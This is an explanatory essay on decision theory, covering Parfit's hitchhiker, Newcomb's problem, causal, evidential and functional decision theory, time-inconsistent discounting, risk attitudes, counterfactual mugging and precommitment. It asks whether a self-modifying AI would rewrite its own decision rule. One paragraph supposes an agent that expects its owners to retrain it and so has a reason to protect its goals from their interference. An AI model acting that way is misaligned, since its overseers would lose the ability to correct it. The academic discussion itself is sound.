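# Dynamic inconsistency and self-modification: would an AI that cannot precommit last long enough to matter?

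## The argument and the terms it uses

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. An agent is stranded in the desert, close to death. A driver offers a lift into town if the agent will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She cannot enforce the deal after they arrive, but she reads people extremely well. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), specify that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy and that an agent left behind loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

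Suppose the agent cares only about its own payoff. Once in town, it gains nothing by paying, because the rescue is already over, so it will keep the money. It knows this while still in the desert, so it cannot honestly say that it will pay. The driver sees the lie and leaves. In the online entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is as selfish as the passenger, so she won't rescue the passenger out of charity. The puzzle also assumes that the agent feels no obligation to keep promises, so it doesn't apply to a reader who would pay for that reason.

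If the driver is 99% accurate for honest and dishonest passengers alike, an agent that would pay in town expects to lose $10,990 (a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000). An agent that would refuse expects to lose $990,000, which is $979,010 more. The argument doesn't require a superhuman driver, because the paying agent still expects to come out $19,490 ahead if the driver is right only 51% of the time.

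An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* when the choice it will foreseeably make later differs from the choice it now wants itself to make then. The hitchhiker is an example because in the desert it wants its later self to pay, but it can see that its later self won't. This inconsistency doesn't require a change in tastes, since the hitchhiker likes money and life exactly as much in town as it did in the desert.

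*Precommitment*, or binding, is an act that removes, penalises or overrides a later choice. The hitchhiker might hand over a watch worth more than $1,000 as a deposit. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his Tanner Lecture on self-command, described the attitude behind such acts: "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences."

A computer program has another option, *self-modification*, which means changing its own program, including the rule it uses to make decisions. A hitchhiker made of software could edit itself at the roadside into an agent that pays in town. The agent that acts after such a change is the *successor*. A separate machine that the first agent builds and puts in charge is also a successor, because the argument does not depend on whether the two run on the same hardware.

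### Two decision rules and Newcomb's problem

Most of the debate takes place among people who agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

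where *a* is the act, the *o*'s are the possible outcomes, *x* is what the agent has observed so far, and the hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did this, that would result". The rival theories share the formula and disagree about how to read the arrow.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. To evaluate an act, it treats the act as an outside intervention, works out its effects, and holds everything else fixed. By the time the hitchhiker has to pay, the rescue has already happened. Nothing the agent does in town can affect it, so a CDT agent keeps the $1,000.

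Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on having chosen it. Roughly, it picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had performed. Yudkowsky and Soares use an example to distinguish conditioning on an act from imagining that only the act had been different. Someone who picks up a $1 bill and leaves a $100 bill beside it probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. Given that she chose the $1, she may well be doing well financially. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100 with nothing else different, she would be poorer.

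The standard case for telling the theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box A holds $1,000. An opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor, right 99% of the time in the past, has already put the million in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has left B empty otherwise. An EDT agent compares the expected payoffs conditional on each choice, $990,000 for taking only B and $11,000 for taking both, and takes only B. A CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to the million already being in B. Its choice cannot alter *p*, and for every value of *p* taking A as well adds $1,000, so it takes both boxes and usually finds B empty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that most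 two-boxers get $1,000 and most one-boxers get a million, but still holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice.

EDT agents do well in Newcomb's problem, but they die in the desert along with the CDT agents. Once in town, an EDT agent already knows that it has survived, so it would learn from paying only that it is $1,000 poorer. The case has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. An FDT agent pays the driver. Writers call a problem *Newcomblike* when something in the world depends on a prediction or copy of the agent's choice, and these are the problems where the three rules recommend different choices.

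How a CDT agent regards Newcomb's problem *before* the prediction matters most for self-modification. If the agent can irrevocably bind itself to taking one box at that stage, doing so causes the predictor to fill box B. Because this is an ordinary causal consequence, a CDT agent will pay for the binding, which is worth $979,000 with the 99% predictor. Almost everyone accepts this step, including defenders of two-boxing.

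### From foresight to replacement

The argument that a dynamically inconsistent agent would not last runs as follows.

1. The agent foresees choices that it now disapproves of.
2. It can change itself or build a successor.
3. The gain from doing so exceeds the cost.
4. It judges this correctly and acts in time.
5. So it replaces itself.
6. So its original decision rule does not matter.

Some causal theorists would object to premise (1), and Yudkowsky (2010) sets out their reply in *Timeless Decision Theory*. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he expects to want something different when the Sirens sing. A CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem expects no such change, since it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at both noon and one o'clock. On this view, the apparent reversal is an illusion because only how much the agent's decision can still cause has changed. This is a good point about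 preferences, but premise (1) is about choices. Before the prediction, the agent wants its later self to leave box A behind but foresees that its later self will take the box. Yudkowsky also uses a broader notion that does not depend on reversals, on which a decision algorithm is reflectively inconsistent when an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one. A decision algorithm is *reflectively stable* if an agent that uses it would keep it when given the chance to replace it. CDT is not reflectively stable, at least for an agent that expects Newcomblike problems.

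Premises (2) and (3) draw support from the fact that software can be edited. A person who wants to keep a resolution needs physical restraint, a contract or a strong character, whereas an agent with free access to its own source code seems able to bind itself by changing a few lines. How far that holds depends on how difficult modification is in practice. Premise (3) also depends on what the agent values, because the agent judges the gain by its own values. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent so proud of its clear thinking that no sum of money would compensate it for giving that up. That agent would refuse the rewrite. He calls such an agent reflectively consistent, but "only trivially so", because it assigns enormous utility to running one particular algorithm for its own sake.

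Premise (4) has an implicit deadline, which varies between problems. The hitchhiker can still usefully rewrite itself while the driver is walking over from the car. In Newcomb's problem, rewriting itself no longer helps the agent once the predictor has made her prediction. A CDT agent that first hears of the problem while looking at the closed box therefore sees no reason to change anything and takes both boxes.

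Steps (1) to (5) forecast what an agent will do, and a two-boxer can accept the whole forecast without changing their view of what is rational. James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, describes a character called Rachel who takes both boxes and admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses the $1,000. She thinks this is a wish for better options and doesn't show that leaving the money behind would have been wise. Pruss (2025) also finds this sort of regret odd but not strong evidence against two-boxing, and sees an instability in one-boxing: once people discover that they are firmly committed to one-boxing principles, it becomes irrational for them to act on those principles. Yudkowsky disagrees strongly about Rachel, but concedes that having reason to replace a decision rule doesn't always show that the rule was flawed. If a superintelligence threatens to kill your daughter unless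 you pick between two boxes by alphabetical order, without weighing the consequences, you should become someone who chooses that way if you can. Whether Newcomb's problem resembles that threat is a dispute about rationality, and (5) can be true either way.

### Where the argument was made

An early statement of the argument is Yudkowsky's blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which a later rerun of the series dates to 31 January 2008. He wrote that an AI built to take two boxes will rewrite itself to take one if it "considers in advance that it might face such a situation". This condition is a simple version of premise (4). He added that an agent that expects Newcomblike problems without knowing their exact form would have to give itself a disposition that does well on such problems generally.

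The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that this looked like a simple case of time inconsistency, the economists' name for dynamic inconsistency. He gave the more familiar example of punishment, where people would like to commit in advance to punishing anyone who hurts them, but once the harm is done they would rather save themselves the effort. Yudkowsky answered that a self-modifying agent would change itself so that it no longer preferred to save the effort. He considers any dynamic inconsistency a defect because it means that the agent is unstable under reflection. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency* later defended Hanson's diagnosis, arguing that the question has no answer until one says when it is being asked. Beforehand, an agent that can commit should do so, and in the moment it should take both boxes. One reply was to ask which program, on that view,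 a designer should put into an AI, since the designer has to choose one and a program that simply takes the highest-utility action at each decision does badly on Newcomblike problems.

Hanson also asked a question close to (6). If a smart creature modifies itself to gain a strategic advantage, it must expect the change to serve its goals, so why should anyone else be concerned, as long as those goals do not conflict with theirs? Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would replace CDT, but he saw little point in studying CDT for an AI that he did not expect to use it for more than 50 milliseconds. He thought the AI would make one general change rather than many small fixes, since it could make its future self do whatever its past self would have wished, including on problems the past self had never considered.

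The 50 milliseconds don't settle the matter, because the old rule selects the successor. The step from (5) to (6) also assumes that agents with different starting rules would pick successors that act alike wherever it matters, and that the original agent does nothing irreversible before it hands over. Yudkowsky rejected the first assumption in the same exchange. He argued that a CDT agent would become a hybrid, later nicknamed Son-of-CDT, rather than a general one-boxer. The hybrid would still take two boxes whenever the prediction rests on facts from before the rewrite. Self-modification, he wrote, lets one of the agent's temporal selves prevail over the others without removing the source of their conflict.

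The question came up again years later in an online discussion of MIRI's early research. The institute, then called the Singularity Institute, had treated decision theory as something to get right before anyone built a powerful AI. This puzzled one participant, because the founders had pictured a "seed AI" that would start with flaws in many or all of its parts, examine its own workings and replace them with better ones. The participant asked why it would not also notice that its decision theory made it exploitable, as the researchers had, and fix that too. One answer was that decision rules may be more like values than factual beliefs, so that greater intelligence does not make agents converge on the same one. On this view, an agent that starts from CDT and an agent that starts from EDT would rewrite themselves into different things, which contradicts the first extra assumption. Another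 participant worried about premise (4), because an AI left to solve decision theory for itself might do the philosophy badly, and its likely errors were subtler than settling on CDT. For example, it might weaken its bargaining position by spending too long simulating the other party.

Conclusion (6) can also be reached without self-modification. Suppose there are many hitchhikers, none able to change their own code, some built to pay and others built to refuse. Drivers would take most of the payers into town and leave most of the refusers in the desert, and soon nearly every surviving hitchhiker would be one that pays. This version doesn't use premises (2) to (4). It assumes instead that others can tell who will keep a bargain, and that those who seem unlikely to keep one lose enough to disappear.

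## Why an agent's later choices can defeat its earlier plans

Premise (1) requires the agent to foresee later choices it now disapproves of. The hitchhiker foresees one because the rescue will be over by the time payment is due. An agent can also abandon its plans because of how it weighs delays, its attitude to risk, or what it learns in the meantime. To repair itself, it has to change whatever produces the later choice, so the repair depends on the cause.

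### Delay

An agent discounts the future when it gives a benefit less weight because the benefit comes later. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days, they would rather take $100 immediately than wait another day for $110. A discount function assigns a weight to each future date. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a rational agent with the wrong discount function would reverse its preference in the same way.

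Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simple model of this pattern. The agent gives full weight to whatever happens today and multiplies the value of anything *D* days away by βδ<sup>*D*</sup>, where δ is a constant daily discount factor and β is an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. For example, suppose an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 has to choose between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 11.

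| Day of evaluation | 10 units on day 10 | 15 units on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Day 9 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

From day 0 to day 9, the agent wants to wait for the 15 units. On day 10, the penalty no longer applies to the smaller reward, which is now immediate, but it still applies to the larger one, which is a day away. The agent therefore takes the 10 units. On day 0, it gains 2.5 units by making its later self wait, so it should accept any form of binding that reduces its reward by less than that. Day 9 is its last chance to bind itself.

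The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which discount functions avoid the problem. He imagined a consumer who has to spread a fixed stock of goods over a period from 0 to *T*. At time τ the consumer picks the plan that maximises

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\; u[C(t),\, t]\; dt$$

where *C(t)* is consumption at time *t*, *u* is the utility it brings at that moment, and λ is the weight for a delay of *t* − τ. In the best plan, moving a little consumption from one date to another brings no gain, because the weighted benefit of consuming slightly more is equal at every date. When the consumer reconsiders later, every remaining date is closer and its weight has changed. The old plan is still the best one only if all the remaining weights have changed in the same proportion.

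Strotz proved that an agent will in general keep to its earlier plan only if the weight λ(*t*) it gives to consumption after a delay *t* equals *k*<sup>*t*</sup> for some constant *k*, which is exponential discounting. In 1956, a consumer who discounts this way gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weights it will give them in 1957, so it has no reason to change how it divides consumption between them. As *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) restates the result, under any other function of delay, the rate at which the agent would trade consumption on one future date for consumption on another will in general change merely because time passes.

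The theorem concerns weights that depend on *delay*. Strotz contrasted these with weights that depend on the *calendar date*. For example, he might care about drinking champagne on 26 September because that day is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. The distance shrinks as the day approaches, but the date of his birthday doesn't change. Weights that depend only on the calendar date can therefore take any shape without causing an agent to change its plan.

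Lattimore and Hutter generalised the theorem to agents whose discounting changes with age. Write *d*<sup>*k*</sup><sub>*t*</sub> for the weight that the agent gives at time *k* to a reward at time *t*. Its plans are stable in every environment if and only if, for each *k*, there is a number α<sub>*k*</sub> such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The later weights have to be a fixed multiple of the original ones. An agent that cares equally about every reward up to a fixed final date, and about nothing afterwards, meets this condition. An agent that always cares about only the next *H* steps does not, because its cut-off moves forward with each step.

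An agent whose planning cut-off moves forward with each step can end up earning nothing. In one of their examples, the agent can cash in at any step, and the payoff rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that looks only at the current step and the next one passes up 1/2, intending to collect 2/3 on the second step. When it gets there, it sees 3/4 one step ahead and waits again. The next payoff is always larger, so it keeps waiting for ever and earns nothing.

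This is an extreme case. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that the agent's loss, as judged by its original weights, is limited by how much its weights differ from one time to another, so rounding errors in an exponential discount function can cause only a small loss. They add that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead and so have a moving cut-off, but this seems to cause few problems in practice, presumably because few games reward endless waiting. An agent that is only slightly inconsistent may therefore gain too little from rewriting itself to satisfy premise (3).

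A discounting agent that rewrites itself won't necessarily become impartial between its earlier and later selves. Strotz compared the problem to a family of brothers who live on the yearly income from an estate. The eldest divides the income, but each year he dies and the next brother takes over, with his own favourites. The eldest could set up an irrevocable trust, or he could give his favourites extra now because they will soon be out of favour. Strotz thought that a person over time is likewise "an infinity of individuals", so an outsider has no single set of wishes to respect. Software could do the equivalent of setting up the trust by freezing its current weights, which by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem always produces a consistent agent. If the agent with β = 0.5 froze its weights on day 0, its successor would count day 0 double and all later days equally. If it waited until day 3,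 the successor would count day 3 double instead.

### Attitudes to risk

An agent that doesn't discount the future can still reverse its plans if it has certain attitudes to risk. For example, it might prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Many people have both preferences, and each seems reasonable on its own, because certainty is appealing and the larger prize seems the sensible choice when both chances are low.

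Together they violate the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. According to the axiom, if an agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer some chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that it gets the same thing otherwise. A 25% chance of 3,000 is a 25% chance of getting the sure 3,000. A 20% chance of 4,000 is a 25% chance of getting the 80% gamble. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If getting nothing has utility zero, the preference for the sure thing means that

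$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000), \quad\text{and so}\quad 0.25\,u(3000) > 0.2\,u(4000),$$

which contradicts the preference for the 20% chance of 4,000.

This becomes a change of plan when the choice comes after a chance event. EconPort, a teaching site for economics, describes a game that ends with nothing 75% of the time and otherwise leads to a second stage, where the player chooses. Suppose the choice is between the sure 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000. Before the game starts, planning to take the sure money gives a 25% chance of 3,000, while planning to gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000. The agent plans to gamble, but if it reaches the second stage, it takes the sure 3,000 instead.

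The reversal depends on two assumptions about the agent. First, it must care only about the overall probabilities of the prizes, however many stages the game has. People often don't, and EconPort uses the game to illustrate the "isolation effect", in which people ignore the shared first stage and look only at the second. Someone who does this plans from the start to take the sure 3,000 and never changes their mind. Second, the agent must disregard the 75% chance of nothing once it reaches the second stage, and economists disagree about whether a rational agent should.

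In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), Peter Hammond thinks it should, and that the fault lies in the preferences. He has defended this view since the 1980s. The philosopher Isaac Levi recounts that Hammond opened a 1988 paper with the "almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts are valued by their consequences, and that Hammond thought the implications of this hypothesis could settle much of the dispute about independence.

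He argues that only the consequences still possible matter at the second stage of the two-stage game, so the agent should choose there as if the game had just begun, and it takes the 3,000. He also argues that the game's structure shouldn't matter, so the agent should make the same choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000 whether the lottery has one stage or two. An agent that meets both requirements gets the 25% chance of 3,000 in the two-stage game, so it must also prefer that chance in the one-stage version, as independence requires. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) states the general requirement that some choice function over consequences must explain the agent's behaviour in every finite decision tree, including whatever remains of a tree once the agent is partway through it.

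Hammond's later paper puts the argument in terms of regret over mistakes that the agent could have recognised beforehand. In an example he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, a man about to buy a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41 because the difference seems small. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such regret in all finite decision trees only if its preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and obey a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Roughly, that principle requires an agent choosing between two options to ignore any event in which both have the same result.

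The sure-thing principle matters when the agent doesn't know the probabilities. In one example, people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. A third of the balls are red, and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. In Hill's (2020) version, the prizes are $10 million. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, because they know the chance of red. If both bets also pay out on blue, many switch to green, because they know that green and blue together make up two thirds of the balls. An agent with these preferences plans to choose red in the first case and green in the second. If it learns before choosing that the ball isn't blue, it faces the same choice between red and green in both cases. If it then ignores what it would have won on blue, it chooses the same colour both times and so breaks one of its two plans.

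Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, disagrees with Hammond and rejects the step of ignoring past risks. He argues that an agent that has come through a risk has consumed it, much as one consumes a meal, and that this can properly affect what it wants next. Its current preferences are its earlier ones, updated for what has happened since. At the second stage, such an agent still takes account of the 75% chance of nothing that it faced at the start, so it compares a 25% chance of 3,000 with a 20% chance of 4,000 and gambles as planned. The drawback is that two agents with the same tastes and the same options may choose differently because one of them faced a risk earlier, even though that risk has passed.

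Others have also disputed Hammond's conclusion. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that a gamble may matter to an agent beyond the outcomes it could lead to. If so, behaviour in games like this one doesn't show that the agent is irrational. Hill argues that the standard treatments misstate the principle of dynamic consistency, and that a better statement of it would not conflict with such preferences.

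An agent that reverses its own plans has a reason to modify itself, regardless of which side is right about rationality. It could change its preferences between gambles to satisfy independence, or it could stop ignoring past risks. Before the game starts, it wants the 20% chance of 4,000, which it gets only if it keeps its preferences between gambles and stops ignoring past risks. So premise (1) can hold for this agent even though the rewrite it prefers wouldn't make it an expected utility maximiser.

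### Learning how the coin landed

An agent that doesn't discount and satisfies every axiom on Hammond's list can still go back on a plan when it learns something. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives it $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. If she never makes a mistake, a plan to pay is worth

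$$\tfrac12 \times (-\$100) + \tfrac12 \times \$10{,}000 = \$4{,}950$$

before the toss, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. After heads, paying costs the agent $100 and gains it nothing. The predictor's skill isn't essential, since paying is the better plan as long as she is right more than 50.5% of the time.

In ordinary problems, learning something new doesn't give an agent a reason to abandon a good plan. What the agent would do after a coin lands heads doesn't affect what it gets after tails, so the best plan combines the best act for each outcome. The agent would choose the same acts if it waited to see the coin. In counterfactual mugging, however, the payoff on tails depends on whether the agent would pay on heads. Once the agent sees heads, it sets the probability of tails to zero and no longer counts any benefit from paying.

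An insurance policy would create the same difficulty if the premium fell due only at the end of a year without a fire. Homeowners would want the cover in January, but in December those who had had no fire would prefer not to pay. Real insurers avoid this problem by collecting the premium first.

An agent that pays on heads is making an *updateless* choice, meaning that it follows the plan that looked best before it made any observations. Before the toss, the agent expects to gain $4,950 from binding itself to pay, so it has a reason to bind itself whether or not it should pay once the coin lands heads. A critic can argue that it should not pay then, because it would be giving up real money for the sake of $10,000 that it knows it will never receive.

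An agent that satisfies the independence axiom can still be dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging. Hammond's trees fix the chances and consequences in advance, so they cannot include a prize on one branch that depends on a prediction of the agent's behaviour on another. Machina's remedy and updateless choice both take account of the branch that didn't happen. Machina's agent does so because of its attitude to risk, whereas in counterfactual mugging an agent with no special attitude to risk would do so because of the predictor.

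### Choices that others predict

The hitchhiker wants the same things at the roadside and at the cash machine, but its act can bring about different outcomes in each place. At the roadside, the driver accurately predicts whether it will pay, so it can in effect choose only between paying and being left behind. In town, it can no longer be left behind, so it can keep the money. A discounting agent, by contrast, has reversed its ranking of the same two rewards by day 10.

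The cause of the hitchhiker's reversal also depends on its decision rule. An EDT agent refuses to pay because it has learned that it is in town. It doesn't reverse itself in Newcomb's problem with the opaque box, where it learns nothing before choosing. A CDT agent reverses itself there too, because the prediction has already been made by the time it chooses. An EDT agent could therefore avoid the reversal by ignoring some of what it observes, while a CDT agent would have to change how it connects its acts to predictions of them.

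This problem can arise without an extraordinary predictor. A company may threaten to slash its prices if a rival enters its market, but once the rival has entered, a price war would only lose the company money. The rival foresees that the company will back down, so it enters. A government that has announced it will never negotiate with hostage-takers faces the same problem each time someone takes a hostage. The company's desire for profit and the government's desire to free hostages are as strong after the event as before.

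A change of goals is a different problem from dynamic inconsistency. An agent that wants to protect a forest might learn that its owners will retrain it next month to maximise timber sales. Like a dynamically inconsistent agent, it foresees a choice it disapproves of and has a reason to bind its successor. But a better decision rule wouldn't help, because the retrained agent could sell timber with perfect consistency. The agent would have to protect its goals from its owners' interference.

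We can tell the cases apart by asking the later agent about a similar choice further in the future. A hitchhiker standing in town with its money would still like to bind itself before its next trip through the desert. The discounting agent that grabs 10 units on day 10 would gladly commit to taking 15 units on day 101 over 10 on day 100. The timber agent wouldn't agree to protect any forest at any date. Strotz made a similar distinction for discounting. In his account, a man drops yesterday's plan even though he has learned nothing new and his tastes haven't changed in any unexpected way, because he has become "a different person with a new discount function", which is the old function moved forward in time.

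### How much foresight helps

A *naive* chooser starts on whichever plan looks best at each moment, ignoring that it will later change its mind. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices, treats them as fixed, and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. Strotz called this "consistent planning". *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) characterises the result as a strategy from which none of the agent's future selves would want to deviate. When the number of choices is finite, the agent can find such a strategy by working backwards from the last choice.

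Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which foresight recovers part of the loss. On the first step the agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses between two ways of finishing on the second step. On the first step it weights rewards on the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. By the second step it has become impatient and weights rewards on the second and third steps by 3 and 1.

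| Plan | Rewards | Value on step 1 | Value on step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | no choice left |
| Carry on, then finish impatiently | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Carry on, then finish patiently | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent carries on because it expects 9, then finishes impatiently and gets 5. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would finish impatiently, so it stops and gets 8. This is still 1 less than its preferred plan would give, because it cannot make its later self finish patiently.

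Foresight helps in some cases but not others. The agent that waited forever to cash in could do better by taking its own later choices into account. If it knows that it will cash in on the second step, it can wait on the first and collect 2/3, which is all it had hoped for. However, under another self-consistent plan it cashes in on the first step and gets only 1/2, so foresight alone doesn't determine what it will do. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to give agents consistent weights from the beginning. Foresight doesn't help at all in the choice between 10 units on day 10 and 15 on day 11, because the agent's only decision comes on day 10, and it will take the 10 even if it knew in advance that it would.

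Saving is a less artificial example. Strotz believed that a sophisticated consumer would behave like an exponential discounter, with a rate set by how steeply its true discount function falls at the present moment. *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors* (2009) credits a 1968 paper by Robert Pollak with the correct solution for consumers with logarithmic utility. In that case, sophisticated consumers, who foresee that they will later want to change their plans, save exactly as much as naive consumers, who do not.

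Sophistication can even be fatal for the hitchhiker, because if it foresees that it will keep the money, it cannot honestly promise to pay. A naive hitchhiker sincerely believes that it will pay, so a driver who can only detect lies will take it into town, but one who predicts what her passengers will do will leave it behind too.

A naive agent sees no reason to rewrite itself. In the three-step example, it would gain 4 from a binding that made it finish patiently, but it already expects 9, so it would give up nothing to get one. The sophisticated agent understands what the binding is worth, but it has already found a way around most of the problem, so it would give up at most 1. Even then, a present-biased agent may keep putting off the change. Some philosophers deny that the agent needs to change itself, since a *resolute* chooser would stick to its plan, finish patiently and collect the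 9.

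## Ways of binding oneself, and whether a rational agent needs them

An agent that isn't resolute has to arrange for its later self to follow the plan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two things people may mean by saying that an agent can bind itself. The agent may have extra *acts* available, each leading directly to the outcome that some course of action would have produced. Or it may have extra *willpower*, so that it always does what it planned.

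Willpower alone doesn't help an agent that maximises expected utility afresh at each choice. If its plan agrees with that rule, the agent would have done the same things without willpower, and if the plan conflicts with the rule, the agent can carry it out only by abandoning the rule. Such an agent can still gain from binding acts.

### Devices, edits and successors

An outside device changes the consequences of a later choice without changing the decision rule. The hitchhiker's watch is one example. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) suggests harsher ones, such as signing over all your money to the political party you like least if you break your resolution, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you do. A penalty works only if it exceeds what the later self would gain by backing out. A device can also work by hiding information. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent about to face two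 transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because it will take both boxes if it sees the million, and the predictor knows this.

Others need to know about a commitment device only if it is meant to change their behaviour. The agent that wants to wait for 15 units on day 11 can lock away the 10 units in secret. Schelling often discussed devices aimed at an opponent, who has to know about them. A general can't frighten the enemy by burning the bridge behind his own army unless the enemy knows the bridge is gone.

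An agent that can edit its own program can bind itself without a penalty. The hitchhiker could add an instruction to pay this driver on arrival and leave the rest of its program unchanged. Meacham calls such an instruction a partial strategy, because it settles certain choices if they come up and leaves the others open. The later self never weighs whether to pay, so a penalty would have nothing to deter. The driver has to detect the change, but she can do so without reading the code. She is good at detecting lies, and once the hitchhiker has made the edit, it can honestly say that it will pay.

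An edit of this kind covers only the situations the agent listed, whereas a successor with a different decision rule can also handle problems the agent never imagined. But other parties have to recognise the new rule, or at least predict what it will do. If a predictor believes the old two-boxing program is still running, she leaves box B empty, and a successor that takes only box B gets nothing.

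The last possibility is a decision rule that leads an agent to carry out good plans without binding itself. Such an agent does nothing in advance, so others have no bond or self-modification to check for. They have to know the agent well enough to predict that it will keep its word. If the plan involves only the agent and its later selves, nobody else needs to make that prediction.

### The value of binding before a prediction

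Suppose a CDT agent learns of Newcomb's problem before the predictor has studied it, and can bind itself to taking only box B. Let *p* be the probability that she predicts correctly, whichever way the agent will choose. If the agent binds itself, it expects *p* × $1,000,000. If it doesn't, it will take both boxes. It then gets $1,000 when she is right and $1,001,000 when she is wrong, so it expects $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. The difference is what binding is worth:

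$$V(p) = (2p - 1) \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - \$1{,}000$$

| Predictor's accuracy | Value of binding |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $0 |
| 0.6 | $199,000 |
| 0.9 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $979,000 |

Binding is profitable once the predictor is slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of current lie-detection methods at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, but warns that it is difficult to measure. The agent should be willing to pay up to $399,000 to bind itself if the predictor's accuracy is 0.7, and up to $599,000 if it is 0.8.

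The formula assumes that the predictor is as accurate about bound agents as about unbound ones. Without this assumption, binding increases the agent's expected winnings whenever it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, because the agent gives up $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000. If the predictor relies on an old psychological profile and can't detect a recent edit, binding doesn't raise the probability, and the agent loses $1,000.

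A CDT agent won't bind itself to a behaviour just because that behaviour is correlated with good outcomes. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer 99% of the time, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two bindings, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one to refuse to smoke. The agent would eagerly accept the first and turn down the second, a point they credit to the philosopher Simon Burgess. It would accept the first because binding itself to take one box causes the predictor to expect this. It would turn down the second because binding itself not to smoke has no effect on the lesion.

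### Acting as if already bound

It seems odd that an agent willing to pay $979,000 to make itself take one box should need to pay at all. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if precommitting to an act is rational, then so is predictably behaving as though one had precommitted. Precommitment takes foresight, planning and often money. An agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act can do without all three, and it can also handle problems it didn't foresee.

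Versions of this idea predate FDT. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990, and David Gauthier defended a related view of plans and assurances in 1994. As Meacham describes their theories, an agent that has made a plan or commitment can be rationally required to follow through, even if standard decision theory prescribes something else when the time comes.

Meacham discusses a case, from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which an agent needs to bind itself even though nobody is predicting its choices. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, making each offer in half the time of the one before, so he offers infinitely many pieces in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its fraction of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. No single piece makes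 the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she is always better off taking it, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think that Eve reasons soundly and is just unlucky to have no way of binding herself. Meacham calls the general form of this defence the *Binding Principle*: if a theory gives bad results only for agents that cannot bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. He rejects the principle, arguing that although Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself, that is a different situation from hers. She would also do better if she were omniscient, but nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice to ordinary people because it gives omniscient beings good advice.

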